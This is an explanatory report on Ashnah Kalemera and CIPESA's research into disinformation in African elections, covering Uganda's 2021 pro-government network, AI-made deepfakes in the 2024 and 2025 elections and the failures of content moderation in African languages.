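# Ashnah Kalemera and CIPESA on AI-driven disinformation in African elections

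## Ashnah Kalemera's work at CIPESA

Ashnah Kalemera is Head of Programmes at the Collaboration on International ICT Policy for East and Southern Africa (CIPESA), which works across Africa on digital rights, meaning the rights to speech, information and privacy online. For several years CIPESA has studied disinformation (false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive) in African elections. AI has made such content easier to produce, and CIPESA's main annual study in 2025 was about AI and democracy. During these years Kalemera has coordinated projects, published articles under her name, contributed to research and spoken at meetings. It is hard to tell how much of CIPESA's thinking on AI and elections is hers, because most of it appeared under other people's names or without a named author.

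According to CIPESA, Kalemera has a bachelor's degree in Computer and Management Sciences from the University of Warwick and a master's in Informatics from Örebro University in Sweden, where she majored in electronic government, the use of digital systems in public administration. Her early jobs in Britain, Spain and Uganda ranged from mobile telecommunications and engineering to public relations. Cyber Dialogue, a conference on internet policy, listed her as CIPESA's program officer in 2014, and she was a Programme Manager by 2018, when she spoke at the re:publica technology conference in Accra. Her title of Head of Programmes seems to be recent, since CIPESA still lists her as Programme Manager on her individual profile page.

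Kalemera's work has changed less than her job title. She coordinates projects in several countries on the use of technology in democratic processes and citizen participation, including training for citizen journalists, mainstream reporters and government officials. She also sits on the advisory boards of International Media Support, which assists journalists, and the Internet Freedom Fund, an initiative of the Open Technology Fund. She has experience running programmes and knows how governments use technology, but this background does not make her a specialist in machine learning or the forensic detection of forged video.

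### What CIPESA produces

Britain's Department for International Development funded the programme that created CIPESA and one sister centre, according to African Studies Centre Leiden's *State of internet freedom in Africa* (2019). The Leiden centre describes CIPESA's focus as policy for the use of ICT in development and poverty reduction, but this omits much of its current work. CIPESA groups its work on its website under the Forum on Internet Freedom in Africa, digital inclusion, data governance, digital resilience, research and policy analysis, and the Africa Digital Rights Fund.

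CIPESA publishes its views in several forms, and the form helps show whose views they are. The most substantial is the State of Internet Freedom in Africa report, which has a new theme each year. It grew out of a 2014 study of six East African countries. Citizen Lab's *CIPESA releases report on Internet Freedoms in East Africa* is about that study's launch in Kampala. CIPESA's *State of Internet Freedom in Africa 2024* (2024) is about technology in elections, and its *State of Internet Freedom in Africa 2025* (2025) is about AI and digital democracy in 14 countries. In 2026 CIPESA turned to digital public infrastructure, the shared systems, such as digital identity, that people use to access government and private services.

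For the 2024 and 2025 studies, researchers reviewed documents and interviewed experts they chose for their knowledge. These methods can show that a fake video circulated and what informed people in the country thought of it, but not what share of voters saw or believed it.

CIPESA also publishes country reports on the same themes. The AI series has separate volumes for Uganda, Zimbabwe, Nigeria and Kenya, among others. These seem to reach far fewer people than the continental study of 2025, which had 16,193 hits on the CIPESA website's download counter, compared with 503 for the Ugandan volume. CIPESA also produces country briefs, such as *Kenya's Digital Crossroads* (February 2025). The similarly named Annual Report is a separate publication in which CIPESA reports on its own work for the year.

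Blog posts are quicker and shorter. Some appear under the byline "CIPESA Writer", but many have one named author, often someone other than Kalemera. For instance, Raylenne Kambua, CIPESA's programme officer for Kenya, wrote its late-2026 assessment of the digital threats to that country's next vote, *Kenya’s 2027 Elections Will Test Its Commitment to Digital and Media Rights*. Colleagues also report on training. Toussi's *Cameroon’s 2025 Presidential Election* describes a two-day workshop where CIPESA and a local partner, ADISI-Cameroun, taught people how to counter disinformation before the poll.

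The Forum on Internet Freedom in Africa is CIPESA's yearly conference, where it launches its annual study. The 2025 Forum ended with the release of the AI report, according to Nanfuka's *2025 State of Internet Freedom In Africa Report*. When the Forum began in 2014, participants mostly discussed who had a connection and how to get information, but the programme has since broadened considerably. CIPESA's *FIFAfrica26 Agenda Reveals Africa’s Tech Ecosystem is Keeping in Tandem* (2026) lists 18 preliminary events and 41 main sessions over four days, drawn from more than 450 proposals, under eight themes that include AI and platform accountability. Outside organisations, including UNESCO, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, took part in the discussions of AI, so an opinion voiced at the Forum may be a guest's rather than CIPESA's.

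### The Africa Digital Rights Fund

Much of what Kalemera has signed concerns this Fund, which CIPESA launched in April 2019 to make small, quick grants for advocacy, litigation, research and digital security training. Its donors have included the Ford Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Swedish and German development agencies. In its 2021 call for fifth-round applications, CIPESA offered between USD 1,000 and USD 20,000 for projects of up to ten months. It suggested 17 themes, which included misinformation and disinformation (as a single theme) but not AI.

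By the tenth round of grants, AI governance had its own heading. In *CIPESA Announces Largest ADRF Grants*, Kalemera reported that the Fund had awarded USD 320,000 to 18 projects in 14 countries, bringing its total since 2019 to USD 1.3 million. There were 430 applicants, a high number that Wairagala Wakabi, CIPESA's executive director, attributed to changes in funding for digital rights and democracy in Africa.

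Two of the 18 grants are closely related to AI and politics. In Guinea, where legislative and municipal elections were due in May 2026, Djikke Media was to hold workshops on fact-checking, open source investigation and deepfake detection. The House of Seshat, a new Ugandan organisation, was to explore how social media and generative AI shape political discourse and accountability. Kalemera was announcing plans, so her article shows what CIPESA chose to fund but not whether the workshops made anyone better at spotting fakes.

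Kalemera's role in the Fund is unclear. She writes about its awards and its grantees' work, and it would not be surprising if she helped run it, since her job is to coordinate multi-country projects. But she doesn't claim any such role in her posts. She writes that applications to the tenth round went through two internal CIPESA committees and an external committee of independent experts, but she doesn't name any of their members. The evidence doesn't show that she manages the Fund or makes its decisions.

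### The terms

Disinformation requires intent to deceive. CIPESA's *Disinformation Pathways and Effects* (2022), a study of five countries, reports that in 2018 a Nigerian presidential aide published falsified images of the opposition candidate Atiku Abubakar to reduce his support.

Misinformation is false content that people spread without intending to deceive. Kalemera describes a likely case in *Africa Digital Rights Fund Supports Mainstreaming of Online Freedoms in Somali Territories*. Journalists who monitored Covid-19 coverage by five Somaliland media outlets in 2020 found that print and broadcast stories repeated misinformation from social media, presumably because reporters had believed it. The same sentence can be disinformation or misinformation depending on who sends it, and outsiders can seldom prove what a sender knew. This has legal consequences. The Kenya ICT Action Network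 noted in 2022 that Kenya had no law that clearly distinguished the two, while its offences of publishing false information could also be used to silence dissent.

Information integrity means that people can find accurate, reliable information and judge where it comes from. An internet shutdown is a deliberate, state-ordered cut or block of the internet or of particular platforms. It can damage information integrity even when nobody publishes a lie because, as Kambua points out, it can silence observers and journalists and leave rumours unchallenged.

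Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video that someone has made or altered with AI, and a deepfake is synthetic content that imitates a real person. After Senegal's March 2024 election, people shared a video that supposedly showed the new president, Bassirou Diomaye Faye, giving a speech. The speaker was actually the politician Ousmane Sonko. Misidentifying him required no AI, but fact-checkers found that someone had used generative AI to translate his French into English, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation.

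CIPESA used "deepfake" more broadly in its 2022 study, applying it to images, audio and video that falsely depict people, objects or scenes. The definition did not mention AI, so a photograph doctored by hand would qualify. The study's finding that deepfakes were in use across all five countries is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that AI was in use there.

Content moderation covers the rules, software and staff a platform uses to find, label, demote or remove posts. For example, Twitter removed a post in which Nigeria's president, Muhammadu Buhari, threatened to punish secessionists. His government then banned Twitter for seven months.

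Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is Facebook's term for accounts working together, with fake accounts at the centre, to mislead people about who is speaking or how popular a message is. In December 2020 Facebook suspended three such networks, with almost 500 accounts, groups and pages in total, which French and Russian campaigns had aimed mainly at the Central African Republic, Libya, Mali and Sudan. CIPESA quotes a narrower Facebook definition that covers only "domestic non-government campaigns", but the broader one is more useful because it fits these foreign campaigns better. Under either definition, a network of fake accounts breaks the rule by disguising itself, even if every statement it posts is true.

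### What carries Kalemera's name

Most of the posts Kalemera signed describe other people's projects, which limits their value as evidence of her own views. Her post on the Somali territories, from around the start of 2021, has the most about false information. It describes how Digital Shelter, a grantee in Mogadishu, trained 100 journalists, activists and human rights defenders in digital security, including sessions on tackling misinformation and disinformation. It also covers a Somaliland Journalists Association survey of 51 people in and around the media. Respondents thought online platforms had been good for governance and human rights overall, but that hate speech, misinformation and a poor grasp of online safety undermined journalists' use of them.

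Also in 2021, Kalemera reported on CIPESA's blog that lawyers from six cities in the Democratic Republic of Congo had formed a coalition to bring digital rights cases. With support from the Fund, nineteen lawyers took a two-day course and studied a case then under way against the country's 2018 internet shutdown. Kalemera mentions disinformation once, in a list of concerns that also includes access and affordability, surveillance and censorship. A third post from that year announces USD 63,000 in advocacy grants to eight past or current grantees. One of them, Jonction Senegal, planned to analyse a draft bill on social media regulation and how it would affect free speech and censorship.

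In these pieces, Kalemera consistently presents false information as one problem among several, and repeatedly discusses it alongside the harm that states do through censorship and shutdowns. But she writes largely as CIPESA's representative. In the Congolese post, "we" means the organisation, and she explains what it supported and why, with little sign of where she might differ from her colleagues.

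Marchant, Ormson and colleagues (2017) list Kalemera among the 14 members of the team behind a report on internet freedom in East Africa, with researchers from Small Media, DefendDefenders and Strathmore University. CIPESA also thanked her as one of seven staff who contributed to its five-country study of 2022. Neither credit links her to a particular chapter or finding, so we know that she took part in the work but not which of its judgements she would defend as her own.

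Kalemera's name does not appear on the later studies, which give more space to AI. The acknowledgements of the 2025 report on AI and digital democracy thank an editorial team of five (Wakabi, Edrine Wanyama, Lillian Nalwoga, Paul Kimumwe and Victor Kapiyo) and 14 country researchers. *A tapestry of actors, attitudes, and impact* (Nanfuka, Kapiyo and colleagues, 2024), a report on countering disinformation that CIPESA staff prepared for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, has four named authors, and she is not one of them. The 2024 elections study lists no individual authors at the front. She may well have helped with any of these, since programme heads do a lot of work that credits omit, but it would be unfair to quote them as her opinion.

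That leaves Kalemera's remarks as reported by others, chiefly those she made in Nairobi in February 2026 at a meeting on Kenya's next election. Lyndcey Oriko, who wrote about the meeting for CIPESA, recorded worries about deepfakes but did not attribute them to Kalemera or any other named speaker.

Kalemera herself has said very little publicly about AI. She appears to have published no essay on AI-generated election content, and no interview or recorded talk by her on the subject has been found, though one may exist. Her one general judgement about AI, in the tenth-round announcement, is that women "remain largely excluded" from conversations about its development and governance in Africa. Otherwise she describes, in a sentence or two each, what grantees planned to do about deepfakes and generative AI. The detailed claims about AI in African elections come from her colleagues and the country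 researchers who worked with them.

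## Uganda's 2021 election and the study of five countries

Uganda voted on 14 January 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic. Yoweri Museveni, president since 1986, was seeking a sixth term, and his main challenger was Robert Kyagulanyi, a singer and politician better known as Bobi Wine. In December 2020 CIPESA published an unsigned brief about the coming campaign, *A Digital Rights View of the January 2021 General Elections*.

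In June 2020, the Electoral Commission ruled out in-person campaigning. The authorities later allowed meetings of 70 people, then 200, but candidates had to rely heavily on the internet and broadcasters. CIPESA doubted this could be fair. About three-quarters of Ugandans lived in rural areas, where the internet was hardest to access. Since 2018, the government had also charged people 200 shillings (about USD 0.05) for each day they used social media, and over five million subscribers had stopped using the internet after the tax began.

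CIPESA's figure of 18.9 million internet subscriptions, or 46 for every 100 people, overstates how many Ugandans were online, because one person can hold several subscriptions. Juliet Nanfuka of CIPESA gives about 12 million internet users, 3.4 million of them on social media, in her chapter of Roberts and Karekwaivanane's *Digital Disinformation in Africa* (2024). Only 1% of the population used Twitter, and journalists, politicians and other influential people were overrepresented among them. Much of the evidence of manipulation in this election therefore concerns a platform that few voters used, since it comes from Twitter.

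Radio was the main source of information for 55% of Ugandans in the 2014 census, compared with 7.3% for the internet. Museveni had an advantage in broadcasting too, receiving 41% of the coverage on radio and 45% on television in the 2016 campaign. The Supreme Court found that the public broadcaster had failed to give candidates equal time.

CIPESA's main warnings were about the state. The authorities had blocked a newspaper's website during the 2006 election, text messages containing words such as "dictator" and "teargas" in 2011, and social media and mobile money in 2016. CIPESA thought they might well do something similar again, and expected them to arrest more critics for spreading "false information". The communications regulator had already asked Google to block up to 14 YouTube channels, and Google had replied that it needed a court order.

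The brief has less on disinformation itself. CIPESA reported that fake accounts were promoting Museveni and two of his rivals, Henry Tumukunde and Norbert Mao. It also said that at least 5,000 bots, or automated accounts, had boosted Museveni during a televised debate in 2016, and that at least one opposition team had used bots that year. CIPESA blamed Museveni for the larger effort, but Nanfuka writes that nobody established whether the American marketing firms working for his party were involved.

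### The pro-government network

The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, was studying disinformation aimed at Bobi Wine when it noticed ten Twitter accounts posting identical text. Tessa Knight investigated the accounts in DFRLab's *Social media disinformation campaign targets Ugandan presidential election* (2021). In one case, eight of them quoted the same tweet by Museveni's press secretary, Don Wanyama, within about four minutes. Seven of the ten gave no personal details and used pictures from sites such as Pinterest. The other three presented themselves as a PR firm called Robusto Communications, a news outlet called Kampala Times and a journalist.

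Knight then found that the firm and the outlet were connected. The first post on Kampala Times's Facebook page was an image with information about Robusto, and Robusto's page listed the same contact number as the outlet's. A Facebook profile named Nakamya Ritah, which had Uganda's coat of arms as its profile picture, shared almost everything Robusto posted, often to several groups. A user called Ritah Nakamya had uploaded most of the articles on the Kampala Times website. A reader could therefore see the same article on a news site, a company's page and in a post by an apparently ordinary citizen, and mistake these for three independent sources.

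DFRLab passed its initial analysis to Facebook and Twitter, which ran their own investigations. According to Facebook's *January 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021), people had used fake and duplicate accounts to manage pages, impersonate at least one public figure, and comment on other people's posts. They also posted in many groups at once to make their material look more popular than it was. One cluster of accounts supported Museveni and his party, the National Resistance Movement (NRM). Another promoted his son, Muhoozi Kainerugaba, as a possible future candidate, and a third commented on opposition pages.

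The network also pushed the hashtag #StopHooliganism after protests over Wine's arrest in November 2020. Some accounts presented old pictures of riots as proof that his supporters were thugs. These tactics didn't require AI, and neither Facebook nor DFRLab reported any synthetic content in the network.

Facebook removed 32 pages, 220 accounts, 59 groups and 139 Instagram profiles on 8 January 2021, six days before the vote. It also removed the pages of seven news websites and the accounts of some of their journalists, editors and founders, according to DFRLab's *Prominent Ugandan news websites implicated in government-aligned social media campaign* (2021). Twitter took down related accounts two days later.

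About 512,000 accounts followed at least one of the Facebook pages, and 441,000 belonged to at least one of the groups. That is a large audience for Uganda, but some accounts were probably counted in both figures, and some may have been other fake accounts. The network had spent only about $5,000 on advertising.

Facebook linked the operation to the Government Citizens Interaction Center (GCIC), a unit of the ICT ministry, but its report does not give the technical evidence for the link. DFRLab's *Facebook removes inauthentic assets linked to Ugandan government* provides some independent support. DFRLab identified at least five GCIC staff among the owners of the removed accounts, and the government's media centre confirmed on Twitter that government employees had lost accounts. One GCIC employee had shared a post asking why nobody had shot Wine in the head when he took off his helmet.

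So government staff clearly took part, but it is less clear that the ministry planned or paid for the whole network. DFRLab found no evidence connecting Robusto or a second PR firm, White Bear Communications, to the government. The GCIC's manager, Duncan Abigaba, who had lost an account himself, denied any organised effort to distort debate, according to *Digital Voter Manipulation*, Samuel-Stone's report for the German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. Facebook may also have removed some genuine accounts. It took down a page in the name of the opposition MP Cecilia Atim Ogwal that seemed to be her own and did not campaign for Museveni.

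### The government's reply and the shutdown

Wanyama told AP that "Facebook is interfering in the electoral process of Uganda". He saw the removals as proof of outside support for Wine, and complained that Facebook had blocked Museveni's campaigners, especially those who used Luganda. His complaint is hard to reconcile with Facebook's finding that the network posted mainly in English, though he may have been thinking of particular accounts, such as the singer Full Figure's.

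On 12 January the government blocked social media and messaging apps. Museveni said the companies were not acting "equitably". On the night of 13 January, hours before polling, the government cut off the internet altogether, as it did again in 2026. CIPESA counts five days of blackout, and Human Rights Watch, which Samuel-Stone cites, counts six. Facebook was still blocked in May 2022, and Ugandans could reach it only through virtual private networks, which disguise where a user is connecting from.

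The government said it blocked social media because of the takedown. But the takedown explains the full blackout less well. Human Rights Watch thought the shutdown had gone so smoothly that officials must have planned it far in advance, and CIPESA had warned in December, before the takedown, of network disruptions.

The shutdown also made false claims harder to correct. Code for Africa's *Debunking election disinformation during Uganda’s internet shutdown* describes how PesaCheck, a fact-checking team, lost its online tools and most of its ways of reaching voters. Africa Check, another fact-checker, found people presenting footage from 2016 and from earlier protests as new violence. CIPESA later wrote that disinformation "became prevalent" while access was disrupted. That may be right, but a blackout also keeps most people in the country from seeing false posts, and CIPESA does not measure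 which effect was larger.

### Manipulation by opposition supporters

Misleading content also came from the opposition. Samuel-Stone reproduces an opposition tweet with a photograph of Museveni altered to redden his eyes and make him look older. Another tweet mixed pictures of people killed in the November 2020 protests with pictures from the 1994 Rwandan genocide, without saying which were which. CIPESA also reports that fake Twitter accounts worked for both ruling and opposition parties in 2016 and 2021.

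Samuel-Stone concludes that the government was the biggest manipulator and that there is no evidence the opposition did this to a similar extent. This is probably true, given a state's resources. Still, Samuel-Stone defines disinformation as something a state does, so the opposition's false pictures could only count as misinformation. DFRLab found the pro-government network while researching attacks on Wine, and that research was less likely to uncover a network on his side.

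### The study of five countries

CIPESA's *Disinformation Pathways and Effects* came out in May 2022 and covers Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Uganda. Kalemera contributed to the study. The researchers and their local partners interviewed 90 people, including journalists, lawyers, fact-checkers, regulators and paid influencers, using the same interview guide in every country. They also read existing research and laws, and analysed examples of disinformation.

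CIPESA found that governments and politicians of all parties were among the main instigators of disinformation. In Cameroon, social media channels allied to the government appeared on the eve of the 2018 election and publicised alleged atrocities by separatists while ignoring the army's. Activists from the opposition party MRC published false videos of large demonstrations. In Ethiopia, CIPESA named opposition groups as the key instigators. The verified page of the Tigray People's Liberation Front, then at war with the government, showed a burning helicopter that its fighters had supposedly shot down, but the picture came from a 2016 article about Iraq.

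Many of the people who spread such material did it for money. CIPESA cites Mozilla Foundation research from Kenya, where organisers paid influencers USD 10 to 15 to take part in three campaigns a day. Some also received a retainer of up to USD 250 a month. The organisers sent content and instructions through WhatsApp groups. Some Kenyans rented out verified accounts that had many followers.

CIPESA lists four common tactics: fake accounts, mass sharing, astroturfing and brigading. In astroturfing, people following a central plan pretend to be ordinary citizens who happen to agree, as in the Ugandan network. In brigading, a group gangs up on someone with a different opinion until other readers miss the original post or come to doubt it. False content often appeared first in WhatsApp groups, where people trusted the sender. Members then forwarded it to other groups and public platforms, and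 some of it reached radio, newspapers and printed leaflets, where people who were not online could come across it.

CIPESA gives most weight to elections and armed conflict as drivers of disinformation, but it also mentions poor media literacy, the money to be made and limits on what people can safely say offline. It concludes that authoritarianism is the primary driver. The interviews and examples make that plausible, but it is hard to test because, as CIPESA notes, none of the five countries is a full democracy. The study therefore has no full democracy to compare them with.

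### Prevalence and votes

The study is better evidence of how disinformation works than of how much there is. Like CIPESA's later studies, it relies on people chosen for their knowledge, about 18 per country, rather than on a sample of voters. The fact-checkers' figures have a similar limit. HaqCheck, an Ethiopian fact-checker, verified nine cases of disinformation in July 2021, eight of them about the war. HaqCheck chose what to check, so the share among everything Ethiopians read could be very different.

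CIPESA puts internet penetration in Uganda at 26% in the text and 52% in a table. The table also lists another country at 122%, which is only possible if it counts subscriptions rather than people. Using the table to estimate how many people disinformation could reach would give a number that is far too high.

CIPESA acknowledges that the effects of disinformation on election outcomes "are not well known, or well-studied", but it also says that candidates who use disinformation gain an undue advantage over those who do not. This is a reasonable suspicion, but the study does not measure votes. To measure the effect on votes, researchers would need to know who had seen particular false claims and how differently they voted from similar people who had not. In Uganda they would also have to separate the effect of disinformation from the effects of arrests, unequal media coverage and the blackout.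 Samuel-Stone thought it nearly impossible to measure accurately how much coordinated accounts had influenced the result.

The broader claims about political systems are also shaky. CIPESA borrows a scheme from Guy Schleffer and Benjamin Miller, in which disinformation weakens strong democracies, radicalises weak ones, intensifies strong authoritarian regimes and destabilises weak authoritarian ones. CIPESA says disinformation intensified authoritarianism in Cameroon and Uganda, destabilised Ethiopia and weakened democracy in Kenya. But it elsewhere classes Kenya as a hybrid regime, not a strong democracy, and its conclusion does not place Nigeria in the scheme.

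A link to violence is equally hard to establish. CIPESA cites a PesaCheck report that the #StopHooliganism campaign further fuelled the protests of November 2020, during which security forces killed at least 54 people. The campaign may have made things worse, but Facebook describes it as a response to the protests, and CIPESA gives no evidence that the posts led to any of the deaths.

### Laws, platforms and recommendations

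CIPESA has stronger evidence for its argument that governments use laws against false information to silence critics, because it can cite statutes and cases. In Cameroon, people who publish news online and cannot prove that it is true face between six months and two years in prison. Kenya's law requires that the publisher acted intentionally, but the police have still arrested bloggers and activists under it, and CIPESA says that the state has been unable to secure convictions. Uganda's Computer Misuse Act of 2011 had led to only nine successful prosecutions by February 2022. But an arrest can frighten people into silence even if no conviction follows. Not everyone CIPESA interviewed opposed such laws. A digital journalist in Kenya said that the country's cybercrime law criminalised some of what the media do, but was a step towards accountability for the public.

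CIPESA asked governments to stop applying these laws selectively, repeal or amend the worst of them, train police and support media literacy. It urged journalists to improve their fact-checking, and civil society groups to challenge repressive laws in court and monitor abuses by the state. Oddly, given its finding that governments are key instigators, it did not ask them to stop spreading disinformation themselves, and it made no recommendations to political parties.

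CIPESA recommended that platforms work more closely with local media and civil society, answer complaints faster and be more open about content moderation. In a post launching the study, Toussi (2022) wrote that the platforms' measures were "ineffective and inadequate" in all five countries. The Ugandan takedown is a partial exception because Facebook acted before the vote, though it did so after outside researchers had brought it evidence. In an early criticism of AI moderation, CIPESA also wrote in the study that AI systems were inadequate as a first level of review and that human moderators might not understand local languages or context either.

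## AI-generated content and moderation in African languages, 2024 and 2025

At least 20 African countries had elections scheduled for 2024, and by then anyone with a phone could use generative AI to produce text, images and voices cheaply. CIPESA staff wrote two studies with those elections in mind. The first, by Nanfuka and colleagues, was the Bertelsmann Stiftung report on countering disinformation, which came out in June. The second was CIPESA's annual State of Internet Freedom in Africa report, which came out in September and has only a few pages on AI.

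The Bertelsmann report, published in German as Nanfuka, Kapiyo and colleagues' *Ein Geflecht aus Akteur:innen, Haltungen und Auswirkungen* (2024), covers the Democratic Republic of Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya and South Africa. The researchers chose these countries to compare authoritarian states with democracies, and elections with civil wars. They interviewed experts, read existing research and ran an online survey of journalists, fact-checkers, network analysts, researchers and human rights defenders. The survey mapped who was working against disinformation.

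They found that many Africans distrusted traditional media and got their news from social media instead. The tactics used to spread disinformation there did not all require AI. In Ethiopia, some pro-government pages posed as independent fact-checkers. Some Congolese journalists took money to cover particular events, a practice known as *coupage*, which helped disinformation reach the mainstream press. In Kenya, influencers paid by politicians recruited smaller ones to push the same hashtags.

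AI is a minor subject in the Bertelsmann report, whose main point about it is that people lack the skills to recognise sophisticated AI-generated falsehoods. In a summary for CIPESA's blog, Ainembabazi (2024) adds that most groups fighting disinformation use only basic or moderate methods, although the people producing it are becoming more sophisticated.

### What happened in the 2024 elections

CIPESA concluded in September 2024 that AI had helped to spread disinformation, but "not to the level widely feared". It added that nobody knew the full extent of AI-enabled disinformation or its effect on elections. Namibia and Ghana had not yet voted; their elections were in November and December.

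Readers could easily miss this caution. CIPESA left it out of its launch post, *2024 State of Internet Freedom in Africa Report Unveils the Promises* (2024), and stressed "the growing threat" of such content "in shaping electoral outcomes", although it had not measured any effect on outcomes.

The strongest evidence of large-scale AI use came from Rwanda. Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub analysed 464 accounts on X that had posted 650,000 messages praising the government or attacking its critics. Operators of some of the accounts used ChatGPT to write posts on similar topics, which they published with shared hashtags. Identical posts had exposed the Ugandan accounts of 2021, but a chatbot can remove that clue by rewording each message. The Rwandan operators did, however, leave ChatGPT commands in one of their images.

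People described these figures less precisely as they repeated them. In its 2025 report, CIPESA wrote that the accounts had used AI to mass-produce 650,000 messages. In 2024, it had written only that the accounts posted that many, so people may have written some of them.

Richard Ngamita of the research group Thraets also studied Rwanda's election and found that much of the synthetic media was "of very low quality". People had swapped or enlarged faces with basic tools such as Photoshop. CIPESA's Africa Digital Rights Fund has supported a Thraets project to protect African elections from AI-driven disinformation. CIPESA features the project in a series on the Fund's impact, which is excerpted in its *Advancing African-Centred AI is a Priority for Development in Africa*. CIPESA therefore has a stake in Thraets's work, but Ngamita's finding hardly exaggerates the threat.

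CIPESA presented its examples to the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together technology companies, researchers and civil society groups, at the seventh of eight meetings on AI and elections. The series began in February 2024, according to the Partnership's *AI and Elections* (2024), and Microsoft and the Brennan Center for Justice were among the early presenters. In the Partnership's *Protecting Global Democracy in the Digital Age* (2025), Christian Cardona reports that CIPESA covered national AI strategies, elections and harmful content. He writes that most African AI regulation deals with ethics and human rights and gives no specific guidance on elections.

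Cardona doesn't name the person who spoke for CIPESA, and CIPESA didn't add a name when it republished his article. The speaker may have been Kalemera, but there is no evidence for that. Cardona writes that the Rwandan government itself ran the propaganda campaign. CIPESA is more careful in its report and calls the campaign pro-government.

### The fake Trump endorsement

Former president Jacob Zuma led a new party, uMkhonto weSizwe (MK), into South Africa's May 2024 election. In March, a 30-second video appeared on TikTok and X in which Donald Trump seemed to endorse the party. It was an altered version of Trump's 2017 interview with NBC. CIPESA calls the video a deepfake but doesn't identify its maker or the software, so it is unclear how much of the picture and sound came from AI.

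Finding the original interview exposed the fake. The interview was recorded in 2017, before MK existed, so Trump could not have been endorsing MK in it. This check works whatever software the forger used, as long as someone can find the source. It would not work on a video generated from scratch, which has no original.

*AI disinformation could threaten Africa's elections*, an article by Gerhäusser and Schwikowski (2025) for the German broadcaster DW, reports that MK itself spread the video. It cites a study by Karen Allen of the Institute for Security Studies and Christopher Nehring of the cyberintelligence institute, who found that the video was the most-shared AI content of the election. CIPESA, drawing on the Centre for Information Resilience, reports that X accounts claiming to be in Russia and Burkina Faso also reposted fake Trump endorsements. One of these accounts had 170,000 followers,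 and its pro-MK posts in general drew almost a million hits each, which doesn't show how many people saw the fake endorsements.

Africa Check found few AI-manipulated videos in the South African election campaign. Most of the false information was real pictures and videos taken out of context, crude edits or invented headlines. Africa Check also found that AI videos could reach a wide audience without looking real. One video, in which President Joe Biden appeared to threaten South Africa with sanctions if the African National Congress won, circulated on Facebook and X even though it carried the words "made with TryParrotAI.com".

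None of these researchers measured the video's effect on voters. The number of shares would be a poor measure of that effect, since some people share a fake to mock it or warn others, and many who welcomed this one probably supported MK already. The video may have made a new party look more important than it was, but that is a guess.

### Fourteen countries in 2025

CIPESA devoted its 2025 annual report to AI, covering surveillance and public services as well as elections. The pages on elections mostly list examples of fakes. In Namibia, one video showed Joe Biden supporting the ruling party's candidate, Netumbo Nandi-Ndaitwah, and another supposedly showed her collapsing, to suggest she was old and unwell. Before Nigeria's 2023 election, people circulated fake audio of opposition leaders plotting to compromise the vote. In February 2025, a senior official in Kenya's foreign ministry, Korir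 Sing'oei, shared a deepfake in which CNN's Fareed Zakaria praised the country's peace diplomacy.

CIPESA now called AI-generated disinformation "a present and growing threat" to elections. The catalogue is good evidence that the threat is present but weaker evidence that it is growing, because CIPESA did not count cases the same way in both years, and a longer list may only mean that researchers looked harder. Some entries are unrelated to elections, such as a video about "maggot milk" and another advertising a cure for hypertension.

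At least one election entry is also doubtful. CIPESA says monitors found over 50 disinformation campaigns using AI images and deepfakes during Cameroon's 2024 municipal elections. But it cites a declaration from June 2023, which is too early to document events in 2024.

The report also covers how people use AI to counter false claims. A coalition of Ghanaian fact-checkers used tools from the British charity Full Fact to monitor social media during the 2024 elections. The coalition also used WhatsApp chatbots and bulk text messages, and worked in 45 local languages. Penplusbytes, another Ghanaian organisation, built a platform to track election disinformation in real time, but announced its launch only on 4 December, three days before the vote. In Nigeria, the Centre for Democracy and Development ran a fact-checking bot during the 2023 elections. Senegalese voters could use an AI platform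 called Jangat-App to compare candidates' manifestos by theme.

These tools seem most useful for finding claims that need checking and for getting answers to voters quickly. But CIPESA relies heavily on the organisations' own announcements and doesn't report how often the tools were right or how many people they reached. Nanfuka and colleagues had found that fact-checking initiatives still had a small reach. CIPESA concludes that measures against disinformation are "largely insufficient" and will probably struggle with the scale of what AI can produce.

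### How moderation fails in African languages

Platforms usually start moderating with a classifier, a program that learns to detect harmful posts from examples people have labelled as harmful or harmless. It scores each new post, and the platform removes, demotes or reviews those that score above a threshold.

A classifier trained on few examples in a language gives unreliable scores, which leaves the platform with no good place to set the threshold for removing posts. Raising the threshold removes fewer innocent posts but misses more harmful ones. Only a better classifier can reduce both errors, and for that the platform needs more examples and people who understand them.

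CIPESA reports that platforms failed to detect genocidal content in local languages during the 2020 to 2022 war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, and that automated systems in Kenya took down a disproportionate amount of legitimate political content, satire and activism. It blames software that was built largely for the Global North and fails to account for context. Satire is especially hard to moderate because a comedian may repeat a politician's insult to ridicule it.

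Moderation can be difficult even in a widely spoken language such as Arabic. In Tunisia, Meta, X and TikTok struggle with hateful posts in Arabic dialects, presumably because these differ from the standard written language. Machine translation might help, and in 2022 Meta announced a model that translates 200 languages, including Tigrinya, spoken in Tigray. But a literal translation can lose the slang or local allusion that makes a post threatening.

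Users can report what the software misses, though CIPESA says platforms are slow to respond. South Africans can also complain to Real411, run by the nonprofit Media Monitoring Africa. Real411's complaints committee investigates reports of disinformation and hate speech and publishes the outcomes, but it depends on the platforms to act. Media Monitoring Africa recorded online attacks on journalists around the 2024 election, and the platforms largely failed to act on them. The electoral commission had a cooperation agreement with Google, Meta and TikTok, but not with X, where the fake Trump video also appeared.

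User reports can also cause wrongful removals. An organised group can report a critic's posts many times, and a reviewer who doesn't know the language may trust the complaints.

Human reviewers are supposed to correct mistakes by both the software and the users. According to CIPESA, Facebook's moderation hub in Nairobi had a critical shortage of Tigrinya and Amharic speakers during the Tigray war. Even if the software or a user flagged a dangerous post, there might be nobody able to judge it. The same shortage makes it harder for users to get a post restored when the software wrongly removed it.

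CIPESA also reports that data workers and moderators in Nairobi, Gulu and Accra earn less than USD 1.50 an hour and have to look at traumatic material. These workers review posts and help train the AI systems. If a company employs too few speakers of a language, its classifier therefore gets fewer good examples and sends reviewers more mistakes.

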